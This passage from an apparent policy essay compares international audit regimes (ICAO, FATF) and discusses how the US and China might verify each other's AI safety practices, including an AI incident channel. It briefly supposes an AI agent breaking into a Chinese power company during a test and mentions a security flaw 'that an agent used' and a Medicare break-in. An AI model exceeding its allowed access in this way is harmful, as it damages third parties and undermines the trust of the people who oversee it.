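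ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can act on what it finds. Its auditors visited Thailand in January 2015, and in June the agency published a "significant safety concern" about how the country certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December the United States barred them from starting new American routes. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator and began recertifying its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

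A government can do well in these audits and still miss a dangerous product. The United States did well in its ICAO audit in 2007, but its regulator later certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019. The audits assess a country's general ability to oversee aviation, so a foreign government can't treat a high score as proof that a particular aircraft is safe.

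The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, goes further. Experts from other countries study a member's laws, spend about two weeks in the country and judge how well the laws work. The FATF publishes their report. If the problems are serious enough, it can put the country on a public "grey list" and later, if little improves, on a "black list".

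Banks treat customers in listed countries as riskier, so a listing can be expensive. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that gray-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

This pressure seems to have changed laws much more than practice. In a 2022 report on its own results, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries it assessed received only low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. AI developers under similar pressure might write excellent safety frameworks and change much less about how they train models.

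Powerful countries also have less to fear from the FATF's grey list. In 2016 FATF evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating on finding out who really owns companies, but the FATF did not put it on the list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required many companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies.

### Certifying countries

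*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a similar system for AI. A new international organisation would certify whether a country's rules and regulators met agreed standards, but each country would inspect its own companies. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. The proposal drew on ICAO and the FATF and covered only civilian AI.

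This would reduce the leakage of secrets, since foreigners would question a regulator rather than the engineers who train the models. But it would also make assurance more indirect, because an American official reading China's certificate would have to trust that the auditors had judged the Chinese regulator correctly and that the regulator had judged the developers correctly. If the auditors and the regulator each had an independent 80% chance of catching a serious failure at the level below, a failing developer would lead to a bad audit result only 64% of the time.

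Penalties would also be a problem between the United States and China. Washington already restricts chip sales to China for competitive and military reasons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Washington issued new rules on 16 November 2026 limiting remote access to advanced chips and servers, and that China opposed them. If China earned a certificate and still couldn't buy the chips, it would have gained little by opening its regulator to foreign auditors.

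Access to other markets might be a better incentive. Developers from both countries want customers in places such as India and Brazil. If those governments bought AI services only from certified countries, American and Chinese developers would have the same reason to want good reviews. But the buyers would have to turn away some of the most capable models until the system was working.

### What rivals could safely share

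A rival may also learn something valuable from a review that reassures it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety research. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by tampering with shared software.

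Bucknall and colleagues found that the risk of cooperating depends on the subject. They thought verification methods and agreed safety procedures might be suitable. Testing whether a model can help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is much riskier, because the testers need sensitive knowledge about them.

Reviews of safety management mostly deal with procedures, which is encouraging. But a review also involves incident logs and security records, and these can contain exactly what a hostile government wants. The options differ a lot in what they give away:

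| What the two sides exchange | What a rival could learn about safety | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident notices** | Whether a break-in was probably an accident | The security flaw that an agent used |
| **Testing procedures** | How carefully the other side says it tests | Which capabilities it worries about |
| **Results of an agreed test** | Whether a model passed, if the tester was honest | How capable the model is |
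| **Visits to developers** | Whether staff follow their own rules | Release plans and security weaknesses |

Reviewers would also need a standard for judging a Chinese developer. None of the 12 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored came from a Chinese company, but some Chinese developers have made safety promises. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, joined American companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance.

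The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that models must not cross and covers loss of human control as well as misuse. Reviewers could start with promises that appear in both American and Chinese documents, such as testing models before release.

National institutes already test models together, though mainly among friendly governments. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release. According to the Lowy Institute, Anthropic has since agreed to joint safety evaluations with Australia's institute, alongside the American, British and Japanese institutes. China was not a founding member of the international network of institutes that these countries helped set up in 2024.

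American and Chinese institutes could begin with models whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek has published the weights of many of its models, so the American institute needed no invitation to test several of them in 2025. If both institutes ran the same test on the same public model, they could find out whether their methods gave the same results without exposing secrets. Each could then use the method on its own country's unreleased models. The other side would still have to trust the result, but it would know what the test measured.

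### The incident channel and the AI dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China took a smaller step. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "communication channel" for incidents. Chinese officials described the same arrangement but kept the term "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first round of talks that month, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

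The announcement left out most of what would make a channel work. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out at the time that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had also written before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

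A channel could still help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American developer's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as writing that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. A quick phone call is useful, but it would not prove the incident was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

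Peer review could make the call more believable. If Chinese experts already knew how the developer recorded its agents' actions and investigated alerts, Beijing would have some basis for judging the records Washington sent. Without that knowledge, Beijing would have to decide during a crisis whether the records were genuine.

A government using a hotline also has to know what happened. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, and a hotline between governments can't shorten a company's delay in reporting.

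In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest either government had come to peer review, though officials can exchange documents about testing without letting anyone check whether their developers follow them.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, suggested that in the next round the two sides could agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences for failing to report, which would make the channel more like the 1986 treaty on nuclear accident notification than an occasional voluntary exchange.

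Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

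None of the written statements released after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. A promise like this might discourage some reckless decisions, but it gives a rival almost nothing to check.

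The governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, United Daily News reported, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported.

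Talks on a narrower subject may have better prospects. Three days before the planned November round, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could agree on a short list of requirements, such as testing whether a model can escape its controls and naming someone with the power to delay the release. Each government could then ask its own developers for evidence on every item, and outside reviewers would have a common standard even if the two countries never admitted each other's experts.
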